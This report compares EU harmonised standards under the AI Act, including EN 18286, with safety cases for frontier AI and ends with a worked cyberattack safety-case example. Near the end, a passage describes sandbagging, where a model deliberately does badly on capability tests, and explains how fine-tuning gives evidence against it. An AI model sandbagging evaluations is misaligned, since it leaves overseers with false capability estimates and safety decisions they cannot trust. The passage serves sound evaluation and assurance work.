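# Harmonised standards and safety cases as ways to show that advanced AI is safe

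## What standards and safety cases are

Harmonised standards and safety cases are two ways for a maker to show that a product is safe enough to sell or use. A standard is a document in which a committee of experts sets out technical requirements and the methods for meeting or checking them. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested in support of a particular EU law. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act) relies on harmonised standards for the uses of AI that it treats as most sensitive. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety cases developed in the British nuclear power and offshore oil industries, and AI developers and researchers are now trying them on the most capable AI models.

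Suppose a company wants to sell software that sorts job applications and suggests whom to interview. The software might mark down anyone with a gap in employment, which would disadvantage mothers, or it might misread CVs in a layout that was rare in its training data. Applicants could miss out on jobs because of such mistakes and never learn why. Some authority has to decide what it will accept as proof that the company has dealt with these problems.

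The authority could accept as evidence that the company followed a standard. A committee has already worked out what a careful maker of hiring software should record about the training data, which tests it should run, what it should tell employers, and how a human recruiter can overrule a ranking. The company follows these requirements, keeps the records and declares that it has met the standard. The authority can then check the records against the requirements. It does not have to judge whether they are the right ones, because others have already decided that for all products of this kind.

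The authority could instead ask for a safety case, in which the company itself has to explain why the software is acceptable. The company might begin by claiming that the software puts no group of applicants at an unfair disadvantage when employers in one country use it to fill office jobs. It then lists the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to harm, such as a score that tracks an applicant's sex through career breaks. It argues that each hazard has a control and that the controls work, and supports the argument with test results where necessary. The authority looks for a step in the argument that fails, for example because all the test CVs came from a different country.

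*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) distinguishes standards from safety cases by what is written down. ("Assurance case" is the wider term for such arguments about any property, such as security.) Any rational way of showing that a system is safe needs a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to support the claim. A safety case documents all three, while standards generally specify only the evidence. The claim behind a standard often comes from the law, and the argument is left in the committee's discussions.

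Rushby's main example is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which list 71 objectives for the most critical software. A developer may use some other method, but only with a rationale showing that the method meets the safety objectives. Rushby points out that this is hard because the guidelines give no explicit rationale for their own methods. The 2011 edition names an assurance case as one way to present the rationale, so even under a standard, developers can use an explicit argument to justify a new method.

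### Rules, goals and processes

A prescriptive rule requires specific measures. For example, after the beam of a pumping engine broke in 1862 and blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery, suffocating 204 miners, British law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. An inspector can check compliance by counting them. A goal-based rule requires an outcome and leaves the means to the developer. US airworthiness rules, for instance, require that the worst system failures be extremely improbable, without mentioning software.

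Standards are broadly prescriptive and safety cases broadly goal-based, but the EU laws behind harmonised standards also set goals. *The 'New Approach'*, by CEN, one of the bodies that write European standards, describes the "essential requirements" in those laws as setting results to attain or risks to deal with, not technical solutions. The detailed prescriptions are in the standards, which remain voluntary. Lawmakers therefore set the goal under both approaches. With harmonised standards, a committee works out how to meet it once for a whole class of products, whereas with safety cases the developer does so for each system.

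Standards also differ in what they regulate. A product standard sets requirements for the product itself, such as a maximum error rate. A process standard covers how an organisation works, such as whether it tracks risks or who signs off a release, so a company can fully meet one and still ship a bad product.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that standards for AI in general can demand risk management, documentation and testing, but cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients. They would leave thresholds to sector-specific standards and also have each provider keep an assurance case. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act to be published, in October 2026, is a process standard that covers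 AI providers' quality management systems.

### Two histories

Under what CEN calls the "Old Approach", European authorities wrote technical specifications into law themselves, product by product, and had to keep updating them as technology changed. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), laws would contain only essential requirements for wide families of products, such as machinery or toys, and standards bodies would write the technical specifications. These specifications would be voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to a harmonised standard met the essential requirements.

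Trade motivated the resolution at least as much as safety did. It opens with the urgent need to deal with technical barriers between member states, and it aims to preserve existing levels of protection while goods move freely. Under the resolution, lawmakers also had to word the essential requirements precisely enough for certification bodies to apply them straight away, even without a standard. In 2026, the EU found that it could not count on this for the AI Act, and it postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late.

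According to Rushby, the British nuclear industry began using safety cases for plant design after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. These early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain considered an American reactor type that used computers for more functions, including emergency shutdown, and the engineers working on its safety case had no good way to account for the computers. They solved this by requiring an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals, which became part of the modern form of safety cases.

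In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens reported on health and safety law in general. It argued that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and weigh cost against risk. Parliament based the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 on these principles. The same year, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and British officials drafted rules that would have required something like a safety case from hazardous installations. After another chemical accident, at Seveso in Italy, the European Community drew on the British draft for a directive that required a "safety report". So the EU has its own older experience with case-by-case justification, outside the New Approach.

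Offshore oil stayed under an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases, and the government adopted them. Rushby says the purpose was to end a box-ticking mentality and make operators responsible for understanding their own hazards. Railways and defence also came to use safety cases, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires one for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients in measured doses.

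The early experience does not apply to every product. The accidents behind these reforms all happened in process industries, where the main safety concern is often how people manage the plant. In many other industries, design matters more than management.

### Who has to prove what

A harmonised standard gains legal force when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation. A product that follows the standard then enjoys a presumption of conformity: authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards states that public authorities bear the burden of disproving conformity. If a regulator suspects that the job-sorting software treats mothers unfairly, and the company has followed a cited standard on that point, the regulator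 has to show that the software does not meet the legal requirements.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so the company must still prove that it meets any others. It also does not protect an unsafe product. Under the 1985 resolution, a member state that finds a product unsafe must withdraw or restrict it, even if its paperwork is in order. The state must then report whether the fault lay in how the maker applied the standard or in the standard itself.

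A company may also ignore the standard, but the burden of proof then returns to the company. Under the 1985 scheme, an innovator who preferred other criteria had to obtain an attestation from an independent body. Such a company is in much the same position as one that writes a safety case, although EU law does not require it to present its proof as a connected argument.

With a safety case, the burden of proof stays on the developer. A regulator who finds a gap in the reasoning can send the case back without having to show that the system is dangerous.

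The two approaches also differ in who makes the hard judgements. For harmonised standards, experts in private standards bodies judge what counts as good practice. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that its officials attend the drafting meetings for AI standards as observers. The Commission reviews the finished text before citation, but it cannot interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. The company then judges whether its product follows the standard. For some products, that judgement is made by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to make such checks. Government inspectors mostly get involved only after this stage.

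A regulator reviewing a safety case has to judge the argument itself, which takes more expertise and is less predictable. Rushby notes that no generally accepted method exists for measuring how strong such an argument is, because the evidence can support the conclusion but never prove it.

### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The job-sorting software would be a high-risk AI system under the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example, along with credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A system's use determines whether it is high-risk. The New Approach fits such systems reasonably well, because a committee can picture a recruitment tool and ask what might go wrong with it. All the standards the Commission has so far requested under the Act concern high-risk systems.

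A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into products that its developer never thought of. The Act regulates these models separately, according to their capabilities. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. These include frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it.

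The Act would also give these models a presumption of conformity if they followed a cited standard, but none exists yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested one. Under the AI Act's *Article 55*, developers can for now rely on a code of practice, which carries no presumption, or show the Commission that some other means is adequate.

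The code looks more like a safety case than a standard in one respect. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for models with systemic risk, the developer sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, decides before release whether the model meets them, and reports its measures to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. A regulator can read that many justifications closely, but could not do the same for every recruitment tool in Europe.

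Both regimes can apply to a single product. If the job-sorting software runs on another company's general-purpose model, the software's maker has to meet the high-risk requirements, while the model's developer is responsible for the model.

### What kinds of evidence exist

The ideal way to compare standards and safety cases would be to assign similar companies at random to one regime or the other and count their accidents over ten or twenty years. Nobody appears to have done this, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because lawmakers bring a whole industry under new rules at once. They often do so just after a disaster, when companies would be taking more care anyway.

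Each approach has a good record, but that record is weaker evidence than it seems because it doesn't show what would have happened under the other approach. Rushby reports that reportable accidents in British offshore oil and gas fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change to safety cases. But British boiler explosions had also fallen, from 561 in the decade from 1866 to 317 in the decade from 1886, and deaths from 636 to 185, with inspection and growing engineering knowledge but no safety cases. Contemporaries credited better design and operation, and the use of drilled rather than punched rivet holes. Rushby also writes that no serious aircraft incident had been traced to faulty software as such, which is evidence in favour of the guidelines.

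The remaining evidence is of several kinds, each with its own weakness. Theory can show what an approach is bound to miss, but not how often that happens. Researchers have compared regimes, run experiments and interviewed practitioners, mostly on a small scale. Dates are firmer evidence, because we can measure how long a standard takes to write and how much AI changes in the meantime. Accident inquiries explain in detail how an approved system failed, but they examine only failures. Recall and accident statistics also cover successes, but they don't separate the effect of the rules from that of everything else that changed. Some rules for other safety-critical products require both a standard and a safety case, which at least shows what experienced regulators thought each one lacked. The most direct evidence about frontier models is the developers' safety reports and the incidents that followed,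 but that record is short and the developers wrote much of it themselves.

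## How harmonised standards work under the EU AI Act

The AI Act states most of its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, and Article 10 requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" but names no test. A harmonised standard is meant to turn phrases like these into steps that a company can carry out and an inspector can check. As of October 2026, only one standard had legal effect under the Act, and it covers neither of these articles.

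### From request to citation

The process starts when the European Commission issues a standardisation request, in which it names the legal requirements it wants standards for. It sent the request for the AI Act to CEN and its sister body for electrical technology, CENELEC, in 2023, before the Act was final, and sent an amended version in 2025. The Commission lists ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The two bodies must report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

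Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join by applying to their national standards body. Seven Commission officials observe the work. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

The committee could have saved time by adopting international standards, but these do not always suit the Act. The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, and rejected it for this purpose, partly because the standard defines "risk" differently. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

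Once a draft standard is ready, it goes out for public enquiry. Any interested party may comment through the national members of CEN and CENELEC. The members then hold a formal vote, and if the standard passes, each must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) reached the enquiry stage in May 2026.

The Commission then assesses the finished text. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail and confirm that their final drafts comply with the law. For AI, the Commission relies on its own staff, although it can hire outside consultants for such reviews. The reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should not interpret the law or leave room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements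 should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

If the text passes, the Commission adopts a decision and cites the standard in the Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard does not fully satisfy the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

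### How far the presumption reaches

Under Article 40(1) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard, or to part of one, has a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

A company has to check an annex, usually called Annex ZA, to find out which legal requirements a standard covers. The annex matches the standard's clauses to articles of the law. The standard's title is a poor guide, because a standard can discuss a subject at length and still give no presumption of conformity on it if the annex does not list the corresponding article.

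### If no standard arrives

As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications, if two conditions are met. First, the standards bodies must have failed to produce what the Commission requested, whether by refusing the request, missing the deadline, departing from the request's terms or dealing inadequately with fundamental rights. Second, the Commission must neither have cited a suitable standard nor expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

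Common specifications give the same kind of presumption of conformity as a cited standard. Unlike with a standard, a provider (the company that places a system on the market) must justify any departure from them by showing that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them, wholly or in part, once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements.

CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines, so the first condition seems easy to satisfy. The second is harder because a late standard may still arrive. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning common specifications. It explained that standardisation reflects the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and it would reconsider common specifications if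 the finished standards failed its assessment. Article 41 therefore puts only modest pressure on the standards bodies, because the Commission would rather wait for their work than replace it.

### Self-assessment or a notified body

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas. In seven of them, including employment, education and law enforcement, Article 43 requires providers to carry out the conformity assessment themselves, whether or not they follow a harmonised standard.

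The exception is biometrics, which includes systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits, sort people by sensitive characteristics, or infer their emotions. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to show that such a system meets the requirements may choose between self-assessment and an outside check by a notified body. A provider must use a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications exist, or if it has not applied the available standard in full. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body must examine the restricted part.

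Once the Commission has cited standards for all the relevant requirements, a company that sells a system for picking out faces in a crowd can avoid an outside assessment by following them. In late 2026 this option was not available, because most of the requirements had no cited standard. The Act as adopted in 2024 has a similar rule for AI in some regulated products. Where product law lets a manufacturer skip outside assessment by following standards, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also follows standards or common specifications for all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

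Standards therefore matter more in biometrics than they would if they only gave a presumption of conformity. They can save a company the cost and delay of an outside assessment, but the product then loses a second check. That is a reasonable trade if the standard is good. If the standard has a gap, every company that relies on it may skip the assessment that could have found the gap.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

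The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems for the purposes of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the publication of Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

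A quality management system is the set of policies, procedures and records through which a company controls its own work. Article 17(1) requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one and lists 13 things it must cover, including procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reporting, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft sent out for enquiry in October 2025, covers much the same topics. Its clauses deal with a system's planning, design, testing, release and monitoring after sale, as well as suppliers, staff competence and the duties of senior management. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system might affect. The published text differs from the draft but has the same subject and purpose.

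The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. It notes that this differs from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, under which customers' expectations also count. Providers set their own "quality objectives", measurable goals for staying compliant.

EN 18286 is a process standard, so an auditor can use it to check whether a company has a procedure for testing its software for bias, whether someone is responsible for the procedure and whether staff followed it. It therefore does not fit well with the Commission's checklist, which favours requirements on products over requirements on a company's competence or resources. The draft standard has clauses on both competence and resources, probably because Article 17 imposes duties on the company, which a standard describing only the product could not support.

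EN 18286 has a limited legal effect, although *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, CEN-CENELEC's announcement of its publication, claims that it "changes everything". Annex ZA of the standard covers only Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The annex does not cover the rest of Article 11(1), which deals with what the documentation must contain and demonstrate. For documentation, the presumption of conformity therefore covers having a current file, but not whether the file shows that the system meets the requirements.

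The presumption may not extend to Article 17. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) refers to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which consists of Articles 8 to 15 and is mostly about the system itself. Article 17 is in Section 3, which is about the duties of providers and others. In its 2025 request to the standards bodies, the European Commission also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. On a literal reading, EN 18286 therefore creates a presumption only for one sentence about documentation, even though its main subject is quality management.

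The wording of Article 40(1) gives this narrow reading some support. It mentions "obligations" as well as "requirements", but only the obligations for general-purpose models. However, the Commission requested a standard for Article 17 and then cited one whose annex lists that article, which would be strange if the standard had almost no legal effect. The Commission also referred to a presumption of conformity for Article 17 when it explained why ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable.

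The broader reading seems more likely to prevail in practice, because national authorities will have the Commission's citation to refer to. A court is unlikely to settle the question soon, since the rules for Annex III systems were postponed in 2026 and apply only from 2 December 2027.

### A recruitment company that follows EN 18286

Suppose the company with the job-sorting software follows EN 18286 in full, and the broader reading of Article 40(1) is correct. Unless the Commission has cited more standards by the time the high-risk rules apply, the company's position will then be as follows.

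| Legal requirement | Position of the company |
|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17(1)) | Presumed to comply |
| Documentation drawn up before sale and kept up to date (Article 11(1), first sentence) | Presumed to comply |
| Contents of the documentation (rest of Article 11(1)) | Must prove compliance |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Must prove compliance |
| Data quality and checks for bias (Article 10) | Must prove compliance |
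| Logging (Article 12) | Must prove compliance |
| Information for employers who use the software (Article 13) | Must prove compliance |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Must prove compliance |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Must prove compliance |

A presumption of conformity with Article 17(1), on quality management systems, does not extend to Article 9, on risk management, because Annex ZA does not list Article 9. The risk management entry is the easiest to misread, because Article 17(1) says that a quality management system must include the risk management system that Article 9 requires. The company may follow a good procedure for finding risks but miss that its system scores applicants lower when they have taken a career break. It must still prove that it has identified and dealt with that risk.

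On data, the company has to show that the CVs used for training represent the people who will apply, and that it has looked for bias and acted on what it found. On accuracy, it has to explain why its error rate is appropriate for software that affects who gets a job. On robustness, it has to show that the software still works reasonably well on a CV with an unusual layout. Under Article 16, an authority can require the company to demonstrate all this if the authority gives reasons for its request.

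The company can use any evidence for these points, including tests it designed itself and standards that the Commission has not cited. Article 17(1) also requires the company to state in its quality management system how it will meet any requirements that harmonised standards do not cover. A company that follows EN 18286 therefore still has to work out and record much of its own reasoning.

Recruitment is one of the seven areas in which providers assess themselves, so no notified body will look at any of this before sale. The company signs its own declaration of conformity, and an authority might not get involved until applicants complain.

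Suppose a group of mothers complains that the software keeps rejecting them. On data and accuracy, the authority can ask for the company's evidence and find it inadequate. On quality management, the authority has the burden of proof, and an example of unfair ranking would not be enough, because even a well-run company can release a faulty product. The authority would have two main options.

One way to challenge the presumption of conformity is to show that the company did not follow EN 18286. For example, its procedures may have required staff to review complaints, but nobody had opened a complaint for a year. The presumption would then not apply, because it covers only those who conform to the standard.

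The authority's other option is to show that the company followed the standard and still fell short of the law. Article 17(1) requires test procedures before, during and after development. If the company had followed every clause of the standard but had no procedure for testing the software after release, the authority could argue that it had breached the article. This would be a harder case to make, since it implies a fault in a standard that the Commission has reviewed and approved. It would also give the member state a reason to object formally to the standard.

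If the company built its software on another firm's general-purpose model, the developer of that model gets no presumption of conformity from EN 18286. Article 40(1) allows such a presumption for general-purpose models, but it covers the obligations in Chapter V of the Act, and the standard's Annex ZA lists none of them. The developer could still use EN 18286 to organise its work, as it could any other management standard. A more suitable standard is not on its way, since the Commission had not requested one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

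### Who writes the standards

JTC 21 has to make choices that affect people outside the industry. For example, a standard on data quality for hiring software could influence how large a gap between men's and women's scores a company may leave uncorrected. Engineering knowledge alone cannot settle this, because it is partly a question about the right to equal treatment. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the EU should not use standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values. It also argues that laws should be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation.

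In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission answered that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This figure comes from a questionnaire that one of the committee's task groups sent out in March 2025, and the Commission's reply gives no response rate. The results are on an internal platform, where the member list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission has no official statistics of its own. Even an accurate headcount would not show who wrote most of the text, and an "independent" may be a consultant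 with corporate clients, the kind of link the complaint wanted experts to disclose.

The Commission also defended the role of industry, arguing that technical specifications need people with technical experience and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because they would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems. This is a fair objection to banning people with a commercial interest, but a weaker one to publishing who employs them. However, the Commission said that disclosure could affect the standards bodies' business model.

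EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standardisation, and all four follow JTC 21. The small-business organisation leads the working group on quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC, the consumer organisation, with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. But their means are limited: the EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. The Commission acknowledges that these organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process.

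### Who may read them

The rules on access differ before and after citation. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which reports on JTC 21's work for a wider public, says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. Outsiders can see a draft when it reaches public enquiry, but not the discussions that produced it.

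Cited standards are different because of a March 2024 Court of Justice ruling in a case brought by two groups that campaign for free access to the law. The Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones the groups had requested. The Commission accepts that it must now disclose such standards. An applicant who wants to know what the recruitment company had to do should therefore be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission. iTeh Standards also sells it online as a PDF (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

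*Is It Really All about the Money?*, a scholarly article on the ruling, explains that free access creates a problem for the bodies that write the standards, because they use sales to pay for their work. CEN and CENELEC responded to the ruling by insisting that copyright still applied and, according to Euronews (2024), that it could limit what people do with a document after they obtain it. People who can read a standard for free may therefore still not be allowed to republish it.

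In an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court's ruling also left open who may see the agendas, minutes and lists of participants from the work on a standard. The Commission considers that such documents are not part of EU law and that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

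CEN and CENELEC explained their position in an annex to the Commission's reply of February 2026. Their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and they regard the public enquiry as the stage when outsiders can comment. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These channels cover what JTC 21 is working on but do not provide the requested minutes and affiliations.

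The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the summary of her decision, says she was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

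The Commission can decline these suggestions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, so a binding duty to publish more would probably have to come from legislation. The Commission's proposal for a new regulation on European standardisation, which would replace the 2012 regulation, is an opportunity to create such a duty (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

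## How a safety case for an AI model is built

Without a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, a developer that wants to show its model is safe has to write the argument itself. Engineers in older industries have a common structure for such arguments, and researchers have been trying it on frontier models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through one example, about cyberattacks, from the top claim down to individual tests.

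### The parts

A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that a model does not materially raise the risk of serious cyberattacks. The claim needs a context, because a model that is safe in one setting can be dangerous in another. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) call this context the scope in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. It should describe the model and its safeguards, who can use it and how, how long the case remains valid, and which changes would require a new one. In their sketch of a safety case, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people build around the model, and has to write a new case once the improvement exceeds that allowance.

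The top claim is too broad to test directly, so the developer breaks it into sub-claims, and breaks those down further until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Evidence can be test results, expert opinion or records of how the company works. The argument is the reasoning for why the sub-claims together are enough to establish the claim above them, and why a particular test result is enough to establish a sub-claim.

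Goemans and colleagues mostly use two kinds of argument step. Decomposition divides a claim into parts. For example, the claim that cyber risk is acceptable can be divided into claims that the risk from each type of attack is acceptable. This only works if the list of types is complete, so the developer has to add that as a side-claim. Substitution replaces something hard to measure with something similar that is easier to measure. For example, if a model fails a set of exercises, the developer might infer that it is bad at finding flaws in real software. This requires the side-claim that the exercises resemble the real task.

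A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step in the argument. One defeater for the substitution above is that the exercises leave out a skill that real attackers use. Rushby compares the defeaters of an argument to the hazards of a system. He recommends that reviewers propose plausible defeaters for every step and check that the argument holds against them, partly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Rushby and the safety researcher Robin Bloomfield later made the explicit search for defeaters a central part of their Assurance 2.0 method.

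### Two notations

A full safety case can contain thousands of steps and pieces of evidence, so engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. The two common notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York. CAE diagrams are made up of claims, arguments and evidence. GSN's equivalents are "goals", "strategies" and "solutions", and it also has elements for context, assumptions and justifications.

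According to Rushby, CAE and GSN diagrams differ mainly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows. The two methods differ more in emphasis, as CAE users tend to write a longer justification for each step while GSN users concentrate on the overall structure. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because its diagrams are simpler for newcomers.

Rushby's main complaint about both notations is that neither defines exactly what all its elements mean. For example, it can be unclear whether a claim still means anything if an assumption attached to it is false. Two engineers can therefore read the same diagram differently, which is a problem if one wrote it and the other has to approve it.

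### A worked example about cyberattacks

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to anyone who opens an account. The developer will run the model on its own servers and will not release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This matters for the safety case because the developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that other people have copied. The top claim is that releasing the model in this way does not materially raise the risk of serious cyberattacks.

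Goemans and colleagues support this kind of claim with an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model lacks the skills to cause serious harm even without safeguards. They wrote a template rather than a case for a real model, so the scores below are invented.

The developer first divides cyberattacks into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks. The developer can list conventional attacks and test whether the model helps with them, but can't do this for attacks that nobody has thought of. For these, it offers evidence that it will watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if it finds any, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency.

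Next, the developer describes conventional attacks as scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main scenario, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer does not have to test every scenario. It starts with those that require the least sophisticated skills, reasoning that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This sensibly saves effort, but it assumes that the same tasks are easy for models as for people, which is not always true.

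The developer cannot let people attack a real power grid, so it uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden string of characters. This makes scoring easy. One set of exercises tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how people do without the model. Suppose that non-experts with only an internet search solve 10% of the exercises, and that apprentices in cybersecurity solve 40%. The threshold is then 40%, because a model that brought non-experts up to that level would have made them more capable attackers.

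The developer now runs two kinds of test. In one, non-experts solve 18% of the exercises with the model's help. In the other, the model works mostly on its own as an agent, with software tools and some human supervision, and solves 25%. The second test is necessary because a person with some technical skill could build an agent that hacks better than they do. Both scores are below 40%.

A low score is reassuring only if it reflects the most the model can do. Testers should try many prompts, give the model useful tools, and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of successful solutions), continuing until more effort brings little improvement. They also have to consider sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. If the score stays low after fine-tuning, that is some evidence against sandbagging, because a model would have difficulty hiding a skill while being trained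 to use it.

The evidence and the remaining defeaters are as follows.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeaters that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can deal with novel attacks before they cause unacceptable harm | Plans for monitoring, revising the case and withdrawing the model | Harm could spread faster than the developer reacts; the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product |
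| The scenarios include the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Research on cyber risk; outside review of the list | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The exercises and the threshold reflect real attacks | Scores of people working without the model; expert judgement | Testers may pick exercises that the model does badly on; separate scores may miss what skills can do in combination; volunteers may try less hard than criminals |
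| The model stays below the threshold | Scores of 18% and 25% against a threshold of 40%; independent review of the results | Errors in running or scoring the tests that the reviewers missed |
| The tests brought out the model's full ability | Results after fine-tuning; test records; outside review | Other people may find better tools and keep them private; a state may have better training data; fine-tuning may fail to reveal a skill |

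The test scores directly support only one of the five sub-claims. The other four depend heavily on plans and expert judgement, and most of the serious defeaters apply to them. A developer can compensate for some of these defeaters by setting a stricter threshold. For example, if it had to stop at 30% instead of 40%, an attacker with slightly better tools than the testers would be less likely to reach a dangerous level. A stricter threshold would not address a developer's reluctance to shut down a profitable product. Goemans and colleagues leave that problem to a full safety case.

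Some of the template's assumptions have also aged. One, made in 2024, was that frontier models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. A developer using the template today would need new evidence to make the same claim about its own model.

An inability argument also stops working once a model becomes good enough at hacking. Buhl and colleagues expected this to happen if capabilities kept improving, and developers would then need other arguments. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes trustworthiness arguments, which hold that a model could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developer intends. It also describes deference arguments, in which AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge that another AI system is safe. Both are harder to support than an inability argument because a developer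 has to predict what a capable system will do in untested situations.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four sub-claims about conventional attacks: that the scenarios are the right ones, that the exercises are realistic, that the model scored below the threshold, and that the tests brought out its full ability. The argument needs all four to be true. If they are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely, the reviewer can multiply:

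0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The reviewer should therefore be only about 81% confident that the whole argument holds.

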